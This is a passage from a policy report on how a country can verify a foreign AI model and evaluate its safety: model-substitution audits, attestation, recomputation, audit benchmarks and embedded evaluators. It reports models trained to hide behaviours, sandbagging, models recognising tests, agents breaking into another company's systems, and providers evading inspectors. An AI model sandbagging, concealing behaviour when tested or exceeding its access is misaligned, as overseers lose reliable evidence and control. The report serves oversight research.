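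| EU: evaluation with access to the model | Documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Same maximum fine | Yes, but the developer has to provide the access |
| EU: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate action | Same maximum fine | Yes, for a closed model; copies of open weights remain in use |
| China: security assessment and filing | Launch of a public service that could influence opinion | Suspension, or blocking of a foreign service | Yes, by blocking |
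| South Korea: safety reports, investigation and corrective orders | Computation threshold for reports; suspected violation for an investigation | Fine of up to 30 million won | Yes, through a domestic representative if the company is large enough |
| UK: tests by the AI Security Institute | Developer's agreement | None | Only if it agrees |
| US: federal tests before release | Developer's agreement | None | Only if it agrees |
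| US: auditors under the White House accord | Company signed the accord | None in law | Only if it signs |
| US: audits under Illinois SB 315 | Developer is covered by the state law | Enforcement under state law | Uncertain for a developer outside the United States |

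## Experiments: is the model being served the one that was certified?

Crash tests are useful only if the tested car is the same as the ones on sale and those cars don't change afterward. Whether an inspector can verify the same about an AI model depends mostly on whether she can obtain its weights.

A hash function makes it quick to check an open-weight model. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. State A can print the fingerprint of the certified weights on the certificate. The official in state B can then download the weights, compute the fingerprint herself and compare the two. If they match, she has the certified weights, and her copy will not change.

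With a closed model, she never receives the file. The developer can send her the correct fingerprint, but that doesn't show whether the machine answering her questions is running the matching model. She has the same problem with an open-weight model that somebody else runs. The largest ones need so much hardware that most users rent access from a cloud company, and the fingerprint of the public file doesn't show whether the copy on that company's servers is the same. Researchers have mostly experimented on rented open-weight models, because they can run the genuine weights themselves and compare the answers.

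### How a service can change without notice

Besides updating a model or changing its filters and instructions, a developer can compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), which reduces memory use and running costs. The developer can also route some requests to a cheaper model, perhaps only when its servers are busy. Users may not notice these changes, and many of them can be innocent. But Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that compression or retraining might unintentionally affect a model's safety.

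Services also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and the bug went undetected for weeks. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies that run Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools.

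An unchanged model also gives varying answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. Answers can still differ with the randomness turned off, because tiny rounding errors depend on the chips and on which other requests the server is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt with the randomness off produced 80 different answers. The official therefore can't conclude that the developer has changed the model just because it gives two different answers to the same question.

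### Comparing answers statistically

She can ask whether the answers vary in the way that the certified model's answers would. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. She then measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $s$ is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, the distance between reference $R$ and service $S$ is

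$$D = s(R,R) + s(S,S) - 2\,s(R,S).$$

If both run the same model, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. If they run different models, answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, and $D$ is larger. To find out how large $D$ could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate $D$ each time. She rejects the service if the original $D$ is larger than, for example, 95% of the shuffled values.

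Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each, it detected compression or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of trials. It almost always detected a completely different model, but it caught swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three quarters of the time. It was weakest at detecting a mild form of compression that many people consider harmless. Even after brief extra training on computer code, the test detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

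The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in summer 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven of them, or 35%, gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company, Perplexity, failed every test, and its version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5, another company's model, did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, which could mean that it had changed the randomness setting rather than swapped the model. One of the three authors co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

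B's official has no reference copy of a closed model, but she can use the same test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. She could save a few hundred answers on the day the certificate takes effect and repeat the prompts every month. This would detect many changes from the certified model, provided the service was running that model on the first day. It wouldn't show whether a change mattered, and it could miss one that did. For example, a filter for questions about pathogens doesn't affect answers about Wikipedia articles, so she would notice its removal only if some of her saved prompts were about pathogens.

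### Services that substitute a few answers

A developer that wanted to save money and avoid detection could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of catching this, and most did badly. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name failed when the system instructions told it to give a different one. When 20% of a provider's answers came from a compressed copy, the test from *Model Equality Testing* raised the alarm no more often than for an honest service.

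*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes an audit designed for this case. An auditor with the genuine weights can calculate how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An honest provider's choices, such as a higher randomness setting or an extra system instruction, tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas an occasional substitute produces a few very surprising answers. The audit therefore corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. It flags the provider if there are more of these than honest configurations usually produce.

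The researchers collected about 144,000 answers from commercial services and mixed them into simulated audits. On 26 services they classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they adjusted two older tests to allow for the same honest variation, neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The table shows the new audit's detection rates for services that advertised Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave answers of ordinary length.

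| What the service substituted | 5% of answers, 200 requests | 5% of answers, 400 requests | 10% of answers, 200 requests | 25% of answers, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 69% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| The previous release, run by a third party | 19% | 30% | 69% | 98% |
| The previous release, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

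The audit is good at detecting the swap a dishonest reseller would make. But a frontier developer is more likely to serve a slightly different version of its own model, which the last two rows suggest is much harder to detect. Both rows concern the same release, so how a company serves a model can matter as much as which model it is. With 10% of answers substituted, the audit still detected the developer-run version in 42% of trials when the answers were short and the auditor fixed the randomness setting.

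The audit also reacts to changes other than a new model. One provider openly added its own system instructions, and the audit flagged that provider in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones. This could help a host state, because system instructions are part of the deployed configuration, but a flag doesn't show what changed. The auditor also needs the weights, which is a larger obstacle because, for a closed model, only the developer or somebody it trusts with a copy, such as A's regulator, could do the scoring.

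*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) avoids this by asking for random numbers. Language models are bad at choosing numbers randomly, and each has its own biases, perhaps choosing 7 too often or avoiding repeats. The method needs only sample answers from a trusted service, which A could collect while certifying the model and send to B. When a service replaced 30% of its answers, the method detected this 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that a pilot test had found easy enough to tell apart.

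The method may be too sensitive for a regulator. When the researchers compared companies that offered the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different, which they attributed to real differences in compression and low-level software. If B treated every such difference as a breach, almost no service could keep its certificate. Imitation can also defeat the method. The paper cites research in which a weaker model, after some extra training, passed as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

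A developer that cooperates before release can make later checks easier. Many services show users a summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor with access to the certified model train a small add-on that makes these summaries use certain words slightly more often. Only the auditor knows which words, and can later check a summary without access to the developer's machines. The check reliably detected models of a different family or size, but it became less reliable when someone rewrote the summaries. It also doesn't prove that the certified model wrote the answer, because a developer could use that model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. The researchers define a model by its family and size, so they don't count a retrained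 version of the same size as a substitute.

### How many questions an inspector needs

Suppose a developer secretly sends 5% of requests to another model. Suppose also that a question exposes the substitute 20% of the time when it reaches it, and never raises a false alarm. Each question then has a 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% chance of revealing the substitution. After $n$ independent questions, the chance of having noticed nothing is $0.99^n$, so for a 95% chance of noticing she needs

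$$0.99^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.$$

An official could ask 298 questions in an afternoon for a few dollars. But she would need many more if answers from an honest service sometimes looked suspicious too. If 1% of them did, she should expect about three suspicious answers out of 298 from an honest service and about six from a dishonest one. To keep the risk of accusing an honest developer below 5%, she would have to see at least seven before making an accusation, and she would detect the substitution only 36% of the time. She would need roughly 1,800 questions to get back to 95%.

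The questions must also be independent. If the developer diverts 5% of users instead of 5% of requests, all the questions from one account go to the same model. An official with a single account would then have a 95% chance of never reaching the substitute, even if she asked questions all year.

A larger problem is that the developer may recognise the inspector. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions and sends any match to the genuine model. Questions from a recognised inspector cannot expose the substitute, however many she asks. Using several accounts helps little if the developer recognises most of them. If she spreads the 298 questions over ten accounts and the developer recognises nine, only about 30 questions can expose the substitute, and her chance of noticing it falls from 95% to 26%. Requests for strings of random digits would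 be particularly easy to recognise.

The calculation also assumes that the developer treats users everywhere alike. Suppose a tenth of all requests come from B, and the developer diverts half of those and none from anywhere else. The overall share is still 5%, but an inspector in A will never see the substitute. An inspector in B would need only 29 questions, provided the developer didn't recognise her. This could happen without any ill intent, for example if the developer serves B from a different data centre that is short of chips or where engineers have not yet installed an update. B's patients may therefore be using another model even if A's certificate is sound and its later checks are honest.

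The best outside check would therefore use ordinary accounts in B, over several weeks, with the kind of questions that hospitals ask. The audit by Mei and colleagues suits this better than most, because it works on everyday prompts and needs only one answer to each. A hospital could supply answers it had already received, and the developer could not have known that anyone would check them. But somebody with access to the weights would still have to score the answers.

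### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, cryptography could prove that each answer came from the certified model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. During certification, the developer would publish a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without disclosing them, and A would confirm that the code belonged to the model it had tested. The developer could then attach to each answer a proof that the committed weights had produced it, and the official in B could check the proof on her own computer. She would have to trust the mathematics and A's word about the commitment, but not the developer, the chipmaker or anyone in country C.

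The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. By one extrapolation, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. Another system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model roughly half that size. Proof generation has been getting faster. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, about 190 times smaller than the 13-billion model. The hardware probably differed, so the comparison is rough. Even a large further improvement would leave these proofs too slow for a busy service.

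After receiving the answers, B could choose a random sample of them, and the developer would prove only those. This would make the burden of proof generation more manageable, but proofs that covered only the model would still not reveal a missing filter.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation requires far fewer resources but more trust. Some recent AI chips, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When the program starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of what it has loaded and uses the key to sign a statement listing them. The official checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the fingerprints against those on A's certificate. Her encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, because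 otherwise the developer could show her a statement from one machine and answer her from another.

This lets her use the simple fingerprint check again, even on a model she can't download. The check can also cover more than the weights. If the hardware also measures the files containing the filters and system instructions, changing them changes the statement.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights running on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Protection reduced total output by 15% with one request at a time and by about 3% with 64 at a time, which is closer to the load on a real service. Users waited 9–16% longer for the first token, a difference of at most 11 milliseconds. These figures may not apply to a frontier model, because it runs on many chips that constantly exchange data.

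The official has to trust the manufacturer, which may be in the same country as the developer. If A is the United States, she would be relying on one American company's hardware to check another American company's claims. Baker and colleagues list verification problems that remain unsolved, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and has no hidden weakness. Someone also has to inspect the serving software, because a fingerprint shows only that the software is the approved version. If the approved version contains a line that sends some requests elsewhere, the attestation will still be correct, but she won't be able to rely on the certificate.

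How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial cheats from hostile states and argues that hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. A developer acting alone would take a large legal risk by opening and altering thousands of chips to deceive a foreign health ministry. The risk would be much smaller if A's government helped. Ansari also finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties need most, such as chips that reliably count their own computations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide adoption. Ordinary commercial attestation is already on sale, so a host state could ask for it now in a hospital contract.

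### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another approach is to rerun the certified model on the same inputs and see whether it gives the same answers. A computer produces its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the checker use the same seed, so that with the same weights, input and settings they should choose almost the same tokens. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker measures how far each token is from the one it would have chosen, and averages this over many tokens.

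With about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting a milder form of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the method struggled to detect a slight change in the randomness setting when the provider and checker used different types of chip, but it worked when the hardware matched. Recomputation adds almost no work for the provider. The checker needs its own machines, but it can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one.

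A variant compares a compressed record of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect a heavily compressed model. A dishonest provider could still write any answer it liked, run the certified model over the text and hand over a correct record, because the record shows only that the model processed the answer, not that it wrote it. The check would at least remove the financial reason for using a cheaper model, since the provider would have to run the certified one as well.

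These experiments mainly covered compression, wrong settings and software faults. A model retrained to drop its safeguards might answer most harmless questions almost exactly as before, so recomputation could miss the change until somebody asked a harmful one.

If recomputation exposed every substituted answer, the official would need to check only 59 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of catching a developer that sends 5% of requests to another model. The official would need 298 if each substituted answer had only a one-in-five chance of being exposed. But if 1% of honest answers caused a false alarm, an honest developer would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 answers, so the official should respond to a single alarm by recomputing more answers.

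For a closed model, somebody has to hold a trusted copy of the weights. A's regulator could hold it, but B would then depend on A again. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both states can physically secure, which would let B check the equipment without taking the weights back to its own country. They list building these clusters as remaining work, along with finding ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial recomputation.

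With such a cluster, B's hospitals could keep their questions and the answers, and B's official could pick a random sample at the end of each month. The developer would supply the seeds, which it must fix in advance so that it can't choose ones to suit the answers. It would also have to supply the system instructions, so an undeclared change to them could show up as a mismatch. Because the questions come from real use in B, there is no inspector for the developer to recognise, and B doesn't have to rely on how the service behaves in A. But the questions contain patients' medical details, which the hospitals may not be allowed to send abroad. The official could instead ask doctors to enter invented cases through their usual accounts, as long as the cases were convincing enough to pass for real ones.

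## Experiments: how much an inspector learns from each kind of access

Even if the official in country B could confirm that her hospitals use the certified model, she would still have to find out whether it is safe. A crash test is informative partly because the inspector has the car, the car behaves in the test as it does on the road, and someone else can repeat the test. It is unclear whether these three conditions hold for the model.

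### From a chat account to the company's files

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary audits of the leading closed models had given auditors only black-box access and a few documents. The researchers considered this too little for a rigorous audit. An examiner with black-box access can query the model but not look inside it. She can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on her guesses about what to ask. She also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

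Black-box access works well for proving that a fault exists, because one dangerous answer is enough. If 300 typical hospital questions all get sound answers, the official can also be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of such questions get bad ones. But she learns very little about rare questions or what a determined attacker could get from the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box testing, because it gives evidence about the particular system under examination. It calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice. This claim has some merit because the official's questions pass through the same instructions and filters as a patient's, whereas an examiner who studies only the weights does not test the filters. But the guarantee fails if the developer, or the model itself, treats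 an examiner's questions differently.

A developer can also let an examiner question a version of the model with its safeguards removed. She still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but she can now measure what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards. She needs to test the public version too, because either result alone would mislead her. Suppose the public version refuses 99 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. If the version without safeguards gives useful answers to 90 of them, safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and she should spend her time attacking them. If it gives useful answers to only two, a missing filter would matter much less.

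White-box access lets an inspector use techniques that questioning the model can't replace. Casper and colleagues list attacks that use the model's internal calculations to find harmful inputs efficiently, tools for interpreting those calculations, and fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show, so testing the model after fine-tuning gives much better support to a claim that it lacks an ability. The paper also describes "de facto white-box access", in which the inspector can run any computation on the model but can't copy the weights. This may be the paper's most useful idea for a foreign inspector, because the risk of theft is the developer's best reason to refuse her access.

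Some claims concern the company more than the model. An inspector can't learn from the weights whether managers ignored a warning or whether the company monitors everything its models do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures, and that some of the worst could arise inside the company, long before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development. An inspector would have needed training records and people to ask about them.

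| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, safeguards on | The service gives a particular harmful answer; typical questions rarely get bad answers | Rare faults and hidden abilities |
| Questions, safeguards off | How much the model could help someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| White-box, including fine-tuning | The model lacks an ability even after efforts to bring it out | What the company serves and how it monitors it |
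| Records and staff | What went into training, what internal tests found, how the company responds to warnings | Anything the company didn't record or its staff conceal |

### Auditors looking for the same hidden flaw

The table describes what each kind of access makes possible, but recent experiments are less encouraging about whether auditors manage to use it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit this. An auditing program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025, examined every copy 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded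 if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many varied texts for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model prompts the tested model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
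| White-box: adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the copies that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the copies with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest quarter of the copies, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

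This is some evidence against the argument that deeper access leads to better audits, but I would not read it as a refutation.

The auditing program often failed to use what the tools gave it. In one case a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming tests, which was directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the program kept asking general questions about code. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that they implanted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

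The official's hospital account would put her in the first row of the table. The three best tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they require control over the raw text that reaches the model. A chat account doesn't normally give that control, so she would need the developer's help to use them.

Trying again would help with only some behaviours, because some are much harder to find than others. Three attempts with ordinary chat would succeed 73% of the time if every behaviour were equally easy to find, but the program identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and deference to users in only 17 of 64.

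All 56 copies had something to find, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an auditor wrongly flags a model that has nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did measure this. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities during a test. One team, led from Britain's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which two. The second team spent 160 hours questioning the models and using white-box tools to look for signs of deception, and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging.

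The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. Five models and one team are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, and the first team was trying to fool the second, as a malicious developer might. Even so, a regulator could hardly revoke a certificate on evidence this weak.

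Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A certifier who wants to know the most a model can do can still fine-tune every model before testing it and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers in the short term, but caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the kind they created.

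### When a model recognises the test

A language model can learn to recognise tests because its training data contains many of them. This is called evaluation awareness, and as with Volkswagen's software, it means an inspector can't assume that users get the behaviour observed in a test.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models they tried, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Much more capable models have come out since, and they are unlikely to be worse at this.

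Inspectors can see some of this awareness, because models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing so, and that measuring this silent awareness is an open research problem. The share of transcripts with such remarks is therefore a minimum estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

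Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction $r$ of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction $a$ of the inspector's tests. She will observe a fault rate of

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-a)\,r.$$

If $r$ is 10% and $a$ is 80%, she observes 2%. Similarly, after 300 clean tests she would normally conclude that the fault rate is at most 1%, but if the model recognised 270 of them, only 30 were informative and the rate could be as high as 10%. She can't correct for this, because nobody can tell her what $a$ is.

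A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly undermines reassuring results, which are the ones a certificate relies on. If a model explains how to make a weapon during a test, it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Fine-tuning partly solves the problem for claims about ability. For claims about behaviour, the best evidence may come from conversations that weren't tests, such as the answers B's hospitals have already received or the developer's own records of how people use the model.

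### Whether a second inspector would get the same result

Model tests are harder to repeat than crash tests because choices that look like technical details can change the result. In *AuditBench*, the same auditor's success rate on the same models ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%, depending on its tools.

Effort matters as well. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate. One who allows ten and counts any success will report

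$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Both figures are correct, but a reader who didn't know the number of attempts might think they described different models. NAAIMES notes that a model also generally scores higher when it is allowed more reasoning before it answers.

Chance adds more variation. If A's institute and B's each ask 100 different questions of the same difficulty, and the model scores 60% in A and 68% in B, chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 questions each, scores in this range have to differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

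The network was set up in November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It completed its first guidance in July 2026. Members agreed that evaluators who compare models should always score answers with the same criteria and graders. But if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, the guidance lets evaluators adapt their prompts to each model, because a prompt that suits one may make another perform worse, so two institutes could follow the guidance and get different results.

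Under the guidance, evaluators should make this flexibility safer by adjusting prompts on one set of questions and computing the final score on another. As a starting point, they might use 70–80% of the questions for adjusting and the rest for scoring. They should also record the model version, the provider, the settings they tried and rejected, and whether safeguards were on. If A's certifier keeps this record, B can repeat the test or at least see why its own result differs.

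Most of what B's official cares about falls outside the guidance. The guidance covers automated tests of ability but excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members had earlier agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. But they had no settled way to test a whole system instead of a model, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There is therefore no agreed test for the deployed configuration that B's patients use.

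Secrecy also makes tests hard to repeat, because B can't run A's questions if A doesn't share them. But if A publishes them, developers can train on them, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Canada's AI institute has proposed that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods and withhold only sensitive material. A and B could also exchange questions in confidence, if they trusted each other enough.

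UK AISI regards independent evaluations as critical for encouraging developers to do better, but considers the science "too nascent" for them to certify that a system is safe. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which B accepts A's certificate as proof of safety, but a weaker one to accepting A's report as one piece of evidence.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Since October 2026, two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged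 exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the architecture of the models, since METR also works for other companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

OpenAI announced more limited arrangements a month later. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, another research organisation, has a six-week project. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. Depending on the project, assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed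 able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

These evaluators can investigate questions that no outside test can answer, such as whether training rewards a model for deceiving its supervisors. They can also check the developer's explanations against its records. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that developers state their safety claims explicitly and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. B's official would find a report organized by claim easier to use than a general account of a visit, because she could see which claims the evaluators had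 checked.

The arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest. METR's right to complain about cuts and Apollo Research's right to describe the limits of its work give outsiders some protection, because B can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine.

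None of the named evaluators is a government body or works for a host state. B could read what they publish, or ask the developer to admit someone B chose, though a developer worried about its secrets would probably refuse.

### Examining a model without taking it away

Another approach is to let the inspector's tests reach the model without letting the inspector see it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both states have verified and that runs computations without exposing either side's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe similar, smaller clusters. An inspection of A's model for B, put together from the parts in these two papers, might go like this:

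1. A and B agree on the site, the topics of the tests and exactly which results may leave the building, such as the number of failures on each topic.
2. Technicians from both states check the machines against their published designs, then seal and guard the room together.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights, along with the filters and system instructions. The machines compute fingerprints, and B compares them with those on A's certificate.
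4. B loads its questions, also encrypted. Both sides can read the program that runs the test, but the developer can't read the questions.
5. The machines run the tests with safeguards on and off, and again after brief fine-tuning if the agreement allows it. A second program scores the answers.
6. Officials from both states confirm that the output contains only the agreed results, release it and erase the machines.
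7. B brings a random sample of answers from its hospitals, and the machines recompute them to check that the developer serves the model it submitted.

Without the last step, B would know a good deal about a model that its patients might not be using.

The agreed results are too small to leak the model's weights. A thousand pass or fail marks contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly a trillion bytes. But 125 bytes is enough for a short trade secret, such as the size of the model or the amount of training data. A malicious test program could report that instead of the scores, so the developer needs to read the program. B could also use permitted questions to measure the model's ability at something B's own companies are working on, which is a reason to agree on topics first.

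The secrecy also creates a problem for B, because nobody can read the answers to check the scoring. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should read transcripts and compare automated scoring with human judgement, because programs misgrade answers and tests go wrong in ways that an average score hides. A and B could agree to release a small random sample of answers, though this would reveal a little more about the model and the questions.

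Some of the parts are already in use, but the sealed room is not.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints and protected areas on AI chips | On sale, but B can't yet confirm that a chip matches its design |
| Automated tests and scoring | In regular use; people still need to check the scoring |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | Works in experiments on open-weight models |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
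| Small cluster that two states secure together | Not built |
| Devices that record traffic between chips, and tamper-proof enclosures | Need design work or suitable existing products |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Could start soon; reliability unclear |

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including military uses that states would want to keep secret. A hospital service involves fewer secrets, so B might get a useful form of verification sooner, particularly if it were more worried about a careless company than about deception by A's government.

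Even a perfect sealed inspection covers only the model the developer submits. The developer could be running a more dangerous one elsewhere for other customers or its own staff. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem and suggest power meters and traffic monitors in data centres, national intelligence, interviews, and protection for employees who report violations. The measures that rely on people need the least new technology, but they work only if somebody who knows about the other model is willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly about it.

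## Government tests of models made abroad

Governments have been testing foreign models since 2023, using much simpler arrangements than a sealed room. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined many closed American models with access from their developers. The American centre, CAISI, has published several tests of Chinese models, most of which it could run without permission because the weights were public.

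### British tests of closed American models

One of AISI's main tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to CAISI (2026), the network has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out its own route through it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in a test published in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By late July, four closed models had completed the attack, and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

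These scores measure what a model can do for a capable attacker, and the developers' filters would interfere with that measurement. UK AISI, as a "trusted testing partner", can have the filters switched off, and it acknowledges that the public doesn't get models in this form. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview, so there was hardly a public version in Britain to compare with the tested one.

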